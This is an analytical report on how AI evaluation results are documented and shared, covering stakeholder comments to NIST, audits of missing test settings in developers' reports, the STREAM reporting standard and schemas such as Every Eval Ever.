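Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts. Agent A always solves the same seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance on every task. The variance of a single attempt on a random task is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, for both agents, but it comes entirely from differences between tasks for A and entirely from chance within a task for B. If a tester runs each task five times, A solves seven of the ten tasks on all five runs, while B can expect to do so for only 10 × 0.7⁵, or about 1.7. A user can avoid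 giving A the three tasks it fails, but can't predict which attempts B will fail.

A record of every attempt would serve both readers who want a breakdown of results across repeated attempts and readers who only want the average. If the tester ran each task only once, no format could supply the breakdown. In that case, the disagreement is about how many times to run each task and who pays for the extra runs.

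### Trade secrets and training data

The Business Software Alliance argues most explicitly for giving different readers different documents. It wants three tiers: the most information for regulators conducting investigations, enough technical information for companies that build on a model to integrate it, and a plain-language overview for the public. The alliance complains that NIST recognises these audiences in its outline but lists the same information for all of them.

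This is mostly a request for restricted access. The alliance accepts that information too sensitive for the public could go to business partners under non-disclosure agreements, or to regulators that can legally protect it. It also wants NIST's standard to work with existing formats. A single format could mark each field with the readers allowed to see it. Someone would still have to write the plain-language overview, since deleting parts of the regulator's file wouldn't produce one, but the overview could be another field in the same format.

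The tiers rely on the mistaken assumption that technical skill and access go together. The alliance says the public largely lacks the expertise to understand granular technical details. But the Princeton researchers are members of the public too, and they have neither a contract with the developers nor a regulator's powers. Outside researchers would need the detail in the second tier but have access only to the third. That would suit developers that want to avoid scrutiny, whether or not the alliance intends it.

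Richards asks NIST to drop algorithm types, model size and hyperparameters (training settings chosen by the developer) from its templates. The Chamber also warns that detailed documentation of training data could breach licences and lead to lawsuits. It praises NIST's template for not over-specifying the format and asks for less prescriptive language, yet says public documentation could benefit from more standardisation. Standardising the headings and letting companies decide what goes under them could reconcile these requests, but the resulting reports would be hard to compare.

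These objections are mainly about how companies build models. Neither letter objects to disclosing temperature, the number of attempts or the harness, unless one reads "hyperparameter configurations" very broadly. The two bodies were responding to an outline on datasets and models, so their silence about test settings is only modest evidence that secrecy is a poor explanation for why those settings go missing. The literature review can't add much, because none of the eight labels its coders used for a recommendation's objective was about trade secrets.

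The case is harder when a reader needs to know something about the training data to interpret a score. If the test questions were in that data, a model can score well from memory. According to CADE, the Center for Democracy & Technology wants developers to disclose any overlap between training and test data. Hugging Face wants systematic audits for such leaks. It cites analyses in which roughly 3% of benchmark questions could be retrieved directly from public sources, and performance dropped by 15% when this leakage was removed.

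A developer could report how much overlap it found without revealing its training data, for example by stating that it searched the data for 500 test questions and found 15. The reader would have to trust the search. This dispute comes closest to the strong form of the claim, because a reader who insists on checking personally and a developer who won't open its training data can't both be satisfied. But having two formats wouldn't reduce their disagreement. An outside auditor working under a confidentiality agreement might resolve it, and a common format could record the result, the search method and who checked. Evaluation Cards can't yet do this properly because it holds such information only in free-text notes. Reuel and colleagues call a dedicated field their most consequential near-term extension.

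### Details that could help attackers

The alliance and the Chamber also give security as a reason to withhold information. The alliance worries that details about a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data could guide attackers. The Chamber mentions adversarial attacks more generally.

This concern conflicts most directly with requests for disclosure when the material requested is test transcripts. The Princeton University researchers consider transcripts necessary for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In a simulated customer service test, they found from the transcripts that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't show. Publishing those transcripts would do little harm, but a transcript from a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might contain the instructions that the tester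 hoped the model would refuse to give. The Frontier Model Forum warns that advanced models may have capabilities in biology and cybersecurity that could lead to irreversible harm.

How widely a transcript should circulate depends on the test as well as the reader. A common format could include fields for whether a transcript exists, who may see it, and why others may not. Readers could then tell whether a transcript was withheld because it was dangerous or was never kept. A developer could still falsely call a transcript dangerous to hide an embarrassing result, but this would be riskier if a government institute could inspect a sample.

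### The cost to small developers

The Center for Democracy & Technology urged NIST to explain how organisations should fit the templates to their size and resources, and how often they should update their documentation. Hugging Face asked for guidance for organisations with limited budgets and for investment in shared tools. Both speak for small developers, so this is indirect evidence of what those developers would say.

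Some requests are expensive to meet. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, which roughly multiplies the cost of running the model by five, and they also recommend testing with reworded prompts and simulated technical faults. A large laboratory can afford this more easily than a team of ten. If the format makes these results optional, small developers can use it, but their reports will omit evidence that a careful buyer wants. This fits the weak form of the claim that differing needs prevent a single shared format.

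Manual checklists also take time to fill in. Reuel and colleagues argue that these checklists duplicate work developers already do for their model reports, and that such documentation has had little uptake. They therefore left out recommendations about steps that published documents are unlikely to show, such as decisions about pilot runs.

Cost is also an argument for one format, because a developer that must write separate documents for Californian regulators, EU regulators and its customers has to pay for all three. Even the alliance, which represents some very large companies, complains about fragmentation and asks NIST to map its standard to existing requirements. Companies have wanted this for some time. Axios' *AI standards please, tech industry tells NIST* (2024) reports that a common theme in comments to NIST was that rules should be easy to adapt to requirements elsewhere in the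 world.

### Different models and different tests

The Frontier Model Forum argues that one set of instructions can't cover all AI. A system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so it is fairly easy to specify how to test it, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The forum therefore wants separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models in an appendix that extends existing standards without replacing them, which amounts to a profile. It also suggests drawing on its own technical reports, which would give its members considerable influence over the content.

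Such a profile might add information about marginal risk, which the forum wants evaluators to consider. Marginal risk is the extra danger from a model compared with tools that people already have. If 30% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 35% can with the model, the model's score is 35%, but its marginal effect is five percentage points. A report on biological risk therefore needs a field for the baseline, which a report on an X-ray classifier can leave out.

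EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, and 17 other civil society groups asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for benchmarks specific to areas such as housing and lending. In separate filings on the security of AI agents, Google called for benchmarks specific to agents, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). These requests are for different tests, but the results could still be recorded in a shared format. For example, reports on a housing bias test and a hacking test can both include the model, harness, settings and score.

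Models and complete systems are also hard to document together, because no single author knows enough about both. The Center for Democracy & Technology criticised NIST for leaving systems out of its documentation outline, since many risks come from how components interact. The Chamber would rather prioritise transparency about models. The Frontier Model Forum wants NIST to distinguish the two clearly, because companies add safeguards to a model before they deploy it. A model's developer usually can't describe every product that others build with it, and a bank with a chatbot can't describe how the developer trained the underlying model. They would have to write separate records, but these could share a format and refer to the same version of the model.

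The parties sometimes use the same word for different things. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that "robustness" can mean either resistance to deliberate attacks or consistent performance across test conditions. A developer could report the first in a robustness field while a buyer reads it as the second. Two clearly named fields would prevent this, but people first have to agree on what the fields should measure.

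## Audits of published reports: what developers disclose

Several research teams have counted what published results include, whereas interviews and consultation letters record what people say they want from a report. The largest count, by Reuel and colleagues, used a database of benchmark results of all kinds. For two smaller audits, people read the companies' own documents. One covered tests for chemical and biological risks, and the other covered companies' transparency in general.

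### Missing settings in 50,000 results

On 4 June 2026, the database behind Evaluation Cards held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Some results describe the same thing, so Reuel and colleagues mostly counted combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric (the scoring rule), of which there were 50,461.

For each combination, their software checked for the few settings needed to rerun the test, mainly the temperature and the limit on output length. The length limit can change a score because a model that reasons in writing may hit it before giving its answer.

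Of the 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required field. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. At least 93% therefore lacked both (95.6 + 93.9 − 96.5 = 93.0), and few records included only one of the two.

Developers' own results included the least detail. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an independent tester. On average, the developers' records filled 0.0% of the basic fields, and the independent records filled 16.6%. The database also had 213 results for GPT-5, 186 of them from independent testers, and only 11 of the 213 included both settings.

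Missing settings would matter less if several parties had run each test, but 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one. That party was the developer in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, the highest share for any type of benchmark, and in 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

In 181 cases, different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. Their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points on a scale from 0 to 100) in 94 of these cases (51.9%). For example, GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7%, from the website LLM Stats, to 98.9%, from Artificial Analysis.

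The 51.9% figure needs some care because it is based on only 181 groups, a tiny part of the database. Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a large difference, apparently because most had no two scores the software could compare. The threshold also ignores chance. On a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers are enough to cross it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 166 models have scores from at least two organisations, but the software flagged only six entries for disagreement between parties. One of the six is Llama 3.2, with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

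### What the database may have lost

Reuel and colleagues audited a database rather than the reports themselves. Its contents come from converters that read harness logs, programs that copy scores from leaderboards, and volunteers. Any of them can lose a setting.

Two sample records in their paper suggest that this happens. One contains GPT-4o scores from Stanford's HELM and lists the harness version as "unknown". Stanford's researchers wrote HELM and ran it themselves, so they presumably knew the version. But the record's source is a summary file of scores, so the record would not include information found only in the underlying logs. In the other record, the company Writer tested a model called Kimi K2 Thinking with its own harness. The record includes the harness's version number and a score to 16 decimal places, but its settings block is empty.

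Leaderboards are another place where settings are likely to get lost. An operator that runs every model with the same settings may state them once, on a methods page that leaderboard readers can check but that doesn't accompany the scores when they are copied into a database. In that case the operator did disclose the settings, but they weren't encoded with each score.

The gap between 0.0% and 16.6% may partly reflect how developers' and outsiders' results reached the database. Outsiders may be more likely to use open harnesses, whose logs a converter can read directly, while developers tend to put their scores in documents and blog posts. Reuel and colleagues checked by hand how well their software matched names, using 200 examples of each type, and found it right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They don't report a similar check on settings. Errors in matching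 benchmark names also affect the 98.2% figure, because a test that appears under two names looks like two tests with one reporter each.

Another of the audit's headline findings, that the median benchmark had documentation for only three of the schema's 28 fields (10.7%), is weak evidence of what the benchmarks' creators published. Most of the fields are filled from "benchmark cards" that a separate program writes automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and the rest 11%. The median benchmark is therefore one without a card, and the 10.7% mostly measures how many benchmarks the program has covered so far.

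### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

The way around these problems is to read the original reports, which requires a list of what to look for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for benchmarks that test whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It has 28 criteria in six groups:

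| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The misuse scenario, and which scores would rule a danger in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, and who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, and how testers drew out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average scores, uncertainty and the number of runs |
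| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it |

No test has to meet more than 23 of the 28 criteria. Three apply only if people grade the answers, and three others only if a model does. Another three apply only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't. A single format can thus cover quite different tests by including some questions only where they apply.

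Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For the number of questions, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. If the tester used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the length of the original and how the tester chose the questions. The points are for reporting alone, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test properly.

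Three team members drafted criteria separately and combined them, and then the team asked 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies for comments. The team changed or removed criteria that experts flagged as too sensitive. It also had five people score two real model reports, and then clarified the criteria's wording. The consultation is only modest evidence that people in these different jobs can work from one list, since commenting on a draft doesn't commit anybody to using it.

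STREAM comes with a three-page template for developers to fill in. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A developer can also leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report.

The standard is strict in that it counts only information in the model report itself. If a report omits human experts' scores on a benchmark, it fails that criterion even if the paper that introduced the benchmark gives them. A low mark therefore doesn't prove that a developer concealed anything.

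### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked these reports for being among the most detailed at the time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks.

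Two of the three reviewers marked most of the tests independently, though only one did the first round for Gemini. All three then discussed the results and settled disagreements. They sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

| Model report | Applicable criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk |
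| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 at best |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 at best |

The three reports did not all fail on the same criteria. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully, when they counted the best treatment of each criterion in any of the reports. Each developer could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others.

The clearest example is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find the problem in a laboratory procedure. All three developers used some version of it. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. The three companies were writing for the same public about nearly the same test, so their omissions should have been similar if readers' needs determined what goes into a report.

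These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the six results. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (For the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder version.)

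OpenAI's virology results show how much the version of a test matters. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and an older model, o1, on questions with a single correct choice. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, had both models pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI did state which version it used, and SecureBio's recommended method came out only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have explained departing from it. But readers of that report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

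None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no sufficiently detailed account of elicitation, and no clear statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues can only guess why. Developers might withhold example questions because these could help an attacker or leak into the training data of future models. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing just one, with the dangerous parts redacted, as OpenAI did in 2024. Developers might withhold details of elicitation because these are commercially valuable. They might not state what would change their conclusion because measurement is still immature, and they may not know in advance how they will weigh several uncertain tests against each other.

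OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published these reports before STREAM existed, so the study can't show whether developers have since adopted it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is less positive about how model reports cover outside audits, and cites analyses in which the quality of reporting had declined. It describes this coverage as inconsistent, even within a single developer, and notes that reports often mention outside evaluators only in abstract terms.

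### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025; republished in a journal in 2026) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers. It is the third and latest edition of the Index. Two people scored every indicator for every company and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average, because the scorers had missed information or the companies disclosed more when asked.

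Five of the indicators concern evaluation results and what a reader needs to check them:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning them | 2 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

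The fall from 12 to 2 fits the economic argument that buyers' suspicion should push developers to publish headline scores but not the details behind them. Wan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that capability results help sell a model while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two years aren't really comparable because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own transparency also fell, from 74% to 30%, and that drop is easier to interpret.

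One company that declined said this sort of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses. The scores go against this claim about differing needs. The four business-focused companies in the Index were considerably more transparent than the others, and three of them took the top three places. IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the Index's history.

Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency mostly reflects how much of a priority it is for that company. Pressures on the whole industry, such as copyright lawsuits, can't explain why IBM met all 34 indicators on how it built its model while Mistral met none. This conclusion seems right, but it doesn't explain why companies' priorities differ. IBM's customers may ask hard questions before they buy, and IBM probably has less to lose by revealing its methods than a company competing to build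 the most capable model. Incentives may also explain why the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index all landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

### Do differing needs explain the gaps?

If differing needs caused the gaps, the fields most often missing should be those that only some people use. Some of those are missing, such as links to a plan registered before the test, which no benchmark in the Evaluation Cards database has. But temperature and the length limit are missing almost as often, and they matter to anyone rerunning an ordinary language model test. Differing needs also don't seem to explain why Google DeepMind left out the experts' scores. The scores were already public, and it's hard to think of a reader who would be worse off for seeing them.

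Differing needs could explain some missing settings, since not every setting applies to every model, but this can't be the main cause. Some companies' reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users choose a temperature. An outside tester has no number to report for these models, though "fixed by the provider" would be just as informative. But reasoning models have length limits too, and reports omit the length limit slightly more often than the temperature. Inapplicable settings also don't explain why developers filled in fewer fields than outsiders did for the same models, since a developer can see all the settings of its own model.

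Confidentiality explains some blank fields better than others. A developer may have spent months working out how to get the best from its model, so it has some reason to keep its prompts and tools private, but disclosing the temperature would reveal very little. Confidentiality also does little to explain why independent testers left most of the same fields blank, since they had no developer's trade secrets to protect. They had no obvious reason to make the models hard to compare, either. Their omissions look more like habit, which is consistent with a failure to coordinate, because evaluators have not agreed that every score should come with its settings.

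Even a real security concern may limit the detail of a disclosure without preventing it. Anthropic and Google both described their defences against model theft in enough detail to earn the point for that indicator in the Index, though both have cited security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators.

The most serious objection is that the original reports did give the settings and the database lost them. The audits by Reed and colleagues and Wan and colleagues are some evidence against this, because people read the companies' own documents and found that they rarely contained enough information to rerun a test. But neither team counted how often the documents gave temperatures or length limits, so the 96.5% figure may overstate, perhaps by a lot, how often the original reports omit these settings. Somebody could find out with fairly little work by checking the developers'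 reports behind the 180 pairs. If most of them state the temperature, much of the problem is in the encoding and better converters would help, but converters can't supply settings that the reports omit.

The overlap between training data and test questions is a different case, because a reader's need to check it does conflict with a developer's wish to keep its data private. None of the 13 companies reported this overlap. But IBM earned the Index's points for describing its training data and for giving an outside party direct access to it, so secrecy is very unlikely to be why IBM left it out. Searching a huge body of text for test questions takes work, and reworded copies are easy to miss. Even an unusually open company may not do the search if no customer or regulator asks for the result.

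## Working schemas and converters: what has been built and where it falls short

Some of the settings missing from the Evaluation Cards database were probably in the original reports but were lost before they reached the database. Most of the database's results come through Every Eval Ever, the shared format and public collection that Batzner and colleagues describe. Every Eval Ever is a practical test of whether one format can serve everyone, because its designers tried to fit harness logs, leaderboards and research papers into a single kind of record.

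### What a record contains

Each record describes one run of one model. It has five blocks:

- **Source:** who reported the result, whether they ran the test or copied the score from a document, and how they are related to the model's developer.
- **Model:** the model's name, and the company that served it or the software that ran it locally.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the length limit, any tools an agent could use, and so on.
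- **Results:** each score, with its metric, its uncertainty and whether lower is better.
- **Per-question data:** an optional second file with every prompt, answer and mark, including an agent's tool calls.

The LLaMA 65B score from HELM would look roughly like this in version 0.2.2 (the identifier and timestamp are invented):

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "mmlu/llama-65b/1760492095",
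  "retrieved_timestamp": "1760492095",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Hugging Face",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "helm", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": { "name": "LLaMA 65B", "id": "meta/llama-65b" },
  "evaluation_results": [ {
    "evaluation_name": "MMLU",
    "source_data": { "dataset_name": "MMLU", "source_type": "hf_dataset" },
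    "metric_config": { "lower_is_better": false, "score_type": "continuous",
                       "min_score": 0, "max_score": 100 },
    "score_details": { "score": 63.7 }
  } ]
}
```

The record for the score of 48.8 would name a different harness under "eval_library", a field that version 0.2.2 of the schema requires but an earlier version didn't. The example has no temperature, length limit or prompt, yet it still meets the schema's requirements because the whole settings block is optional.

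Contributors can't add their own fields at the top level of the schema, but they can put anything they like in the "additional_details" slots inside the blocks. Batzner and colleagues added a field to the schema itself only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to report it in future. They took structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110, including leaderboard operators, governance experts and people in industry. A format built this way will suit most existing reports, but it can't have many fields for information that nobody reports yet.

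New versions of the schema add fields without changing old records. Nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in the collection with a label. Each run also gets its own random identifier, so the collection can keep both LLaMA scores.

### Converters and their guesses

Contributors rarely write these records by hand. Batzner and colleagues supply converters for UK AISI's Inspect, Stanford's HELM, and lm-eval-harness, the EleutherAI harness from the LLaMA case. These three harnesses save much the same information in quite different ways.

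| Harness | How it saves a run | Where the converter guesses or falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | One log, with sections for the task, plan, scores, statistics and questions | Works out from the messages whether the test was a single question, a conversation or an agent task |
| HELM | Up to five files, each with part of the information | May leave the overall scores empty if the summary file is missing |
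| lm-eval-harness | One results file, plus optional files of individual answers | Picks the model's name out of a string of options, and marks an answer wrong if it finds no numeric score |

Much of the conversion work is routine and deals with differences that don't affect readers' needs. For example, lm-eval-harness records whether higher scores are better and Every Eval Ever records whether lower scores are better, so the converter reverses the true/false value.

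Some of the converter's guesses could distort scores. For example, it records missing marks as wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, the log has no marks for 50 of them, and the model got 80% of the other 950 right. Anyone who recalculates the average from the converted file will get 76%. This is a fixable flaw in one program, but a reader who sees only the converted file can't easily notice it.

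Volunteers have written 15 more converters, mostly for public leaderboards. By 4 May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 source formats. The model count is somewhat inflated, since the 25 most-tested "models" include both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", as well as "Human". The collection also relies heavily on one source, with 71% of the runs coming from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers.

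Still, results from all 31 formats fit in a single schema, which is strong evidence against the claim that differing needs make a shared encoding impossible, at least for numerical scores.

### Which fields stay empty

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each source format fills in a field, and then averaged over the 31 formats:

| Field | Average share of rows filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
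| Link to the benchmark | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Length limit | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

This average gives a small, careful leaderboard as much weight as alphaXiv. If every row counts equally, the inference platform is known for only about 1% of runs.

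The most worrying gaps in the table are the details that may be impossible to recover later, not those with the lowest figures. The temperature belongs to a particular run, so it may be lost if the tester didn't record it. A model's licence is the same in every test, so somebody can look it up later and add it. Reuel and colleagues do this for some facts about models, using public catalogues.

A field can also be filled in and still be unclear. The EvalEval Coalition, a community of more than 500 people that runs both Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, reviewed the schema in July 2026. Its *Review summary* lists 79 open comments and no resolved ones. Contributors disagreed about whether "source" means the source of the test questions or of the score. One complained that an average over a whole suite of tests looks the same as a score on a single test, so their software has to guess which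 it is reading. The project also hadn't settled how to label the relationship between tester and developer when a website such as LLM Stats republishes scores from elsewhere.

The commenters all want usable records, and none of these disputes is between groups such as regulators and developers. The disputes come from the ordinary difficulty of defining terms, which suggests that even the encoding is still immature.

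### What the reruns found

A shared format works quite well for Llama 2 7B's two perplexity scores, 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The lm-eval-harness converter keeps the names "word_perplexity" and "byte_perplexity", so software won't accidentally average those scores with per-token ones.

This matters when people compare models. OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's per token, but 72% of OPT's per word. The gap changes because Llama splits the same text into more tokens. Calculated from the published scores, Llama uses about 1.28 tokens per word (ln 8.79 / ln 5.47), against about 1.05 for OPT.

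Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 benchmarks on each of three small models that Stanford had tested with HELM. They converted both sets of results to Every Eval Ever and compared them question by question. Most of the 42 comparisons showed close agreement, and the exceptions had quite different causes.

On the Entity-Matching test, the official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions, numbered identically, but had no questions in common. HELM picks the questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, had put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different questions. The comparison failed visibly because the converter identifies each question by a fingerprint calculated from its text and correct answer. Matching by question number would have compared answers to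 different questions.

On a reasoning test, the model Pythia had an official score of zero but scored higher in a rerun. The questions were the same, and HELM's recipe set the temperature to 0, limited answers to 20 tokens and stopped each answer at a line break. In the official run, the model began each answer with a line break, so HELM's stop rule left every answer empty. The official run apparently used an outside company's servers, while the rerun used a local copy of the model. Every Eval Ever showed the empty answers, but the researchers had to search HELM's own files and source code to find the cause.

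WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement between runs is normal. If a model has probability *p* of getting a mark on a question, two independent runs agree on that mark with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With *p* at 4%, that is about 92%, close to the agreement the researchers found. They didn't report *p*, and real questions vary in difficulty, which raises agreement. The official file also held only one answer per question, although HELM's settings called for five.

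These cases show the limits of disclosing all settings. The reasoning test gave different scores even though both runs used the same settings, and WikiFact's recorded setting apparently didn't match the file's contents. A regulator who needs comparable scores would have to standardise the method, and probably the software versions too.

### Two views of the same data

Evaluation Cards takes records from Every Eval Ever, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and displays the result in two ways. The default view is for officials and other non-specialists. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, this view ranks a model against its peers on each benchmark and shows one score. A short note explains what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

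The researcher view shows the number of reported results, their mean and their range. A researcher can open each row to see every source's score and settings. If scores disagree, the software lists the settings that differ, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt.

Both views use the same records, but the simple one can mislead because it shows the median when a model has several results on a benchmark. If LLaMA 65B's only MMLU scores were 63.7 and 48.8, the median would be 56.25, a score no harness produced. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* says "We do not impute", but showing such a median comes close to imputing. Showing the range would be nearly as short and less misleading.

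One record can also serve buyers, who care about price. Batzner and colleagues used the collection to compare agents on both accuracy and cost. On CocoaBench, two agent programs running GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy, 45.1%, but one cost about $0.70 per task and the other $1.00. On another test, CORE-Bench Hard, the better program depended on the model inside it:

| Model | Agent program | Accuracy | Total cost |
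|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |

A researcher who only wants accuracy can ignore the last column. It does no harm by being there.

### Community Evals, OpenEval and Drupal

Other groups have built formats with different priorities. Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 to display scores on the pages where people download models. A result there needs only the dataset, the task and the score, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and a badge shows whether it came from the model's author, the community or an independent check.

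The coalition has written a converter from Every Eval Ever to this format. It copies the dataset, task, score and date, and adds a link to the full record. The copy omits nearly all of the record's detail, but readers can follow the link to see it. If the model's page already has a different score, the converter flags the conflict and leaves the existing score in place. So far it handles four benchmarks, and it skips models with no page on Hugging Face, which probably excludes many of the leading closed models.

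The two projects have different rules about unwelcome results. A developer can't remove a valid record from Every Eval Ever, but InfoQ (2026) reports that model authors on Hugging Face can close proposed scores or hide results associated with their models. The site keeps a history of changes, so a determined reader might find out, but most people looking at the page wouldn't. This difference would remain even if both projects used the same fields, because it is about who controls the display.

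The main record in OpenEval is a question, with every model's answers and marks listed beneath it, whereas in Every Eval Ever it is a run, and the answers to each question are optional. Organizing records by question suits researchers who want to know which questions are too easy, or which ones separate good models from bad. OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* page reports more than 225,000 questions and 8 million answers from 64 benchmarks.

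That difference in needs is real, but it mostly affects how the data is arranged. A program that has all the answers can group them by question or by run. It can't recover individual answers from averages, so a tester who publishes only a score has nothing to contribute to OpenEval. Batzner and colleagues say they are working with a project that collects question-level data, apparently OpenEval, to add its results to their own collection.

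Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, is the best example of outsiders adopting the schema. Four of its AI projects were each working on how to write, run and share tests. Drupal's contributors worried that the projects would duplicate work in incompatible ways, so they proposed that each project keep its own internal format and write an adapter to Every Eval Ever. They first wanted to add a Drupal section at the top level of the record, but according to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*, they dropped this idea because the top level is closed to new fields, and put their own information in the "additional_details" slots.

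Any tool that reads Every Eval Ever should therefore be able to read the main fields of a Drupal result, though only Drupal's own tools will be able to interpret the extra fields. Economists would expect this design, a common core with additions, to work when people disagree about only a few fields. But as of May 2026, the plan had produced only a proof of concept and a filed request for the first adapter. Drupal's developers also have no reason to fear comparison, so we can learn little from their case about companies that do.

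### Whether frontier developers take part

None of these projects' documents names a leading developer that submits its own results. Batzner and colleagues' list of sources has no entry for OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind appears with 108 runs, or 0.05% of the total, but a volunteer may have copied those from something the company published. The EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* calls on all developers to submit results through their own accounts and offers a badge to those that do, but it doesn't name any that have.

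Evaluation Cards contains developers' results. By November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* listed 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 8% were first-party, meaning that the developer ran the test, but that label doesn't show who entered the score.

It's hard to blame this on differing needs. A developer could take a score already in its model report, fill in the few required fields and submit it. That would reveal nothing new, so confidentiality can't be the reason for these scores either. The work is small, although a developer with a private harness would have to write its own converter.

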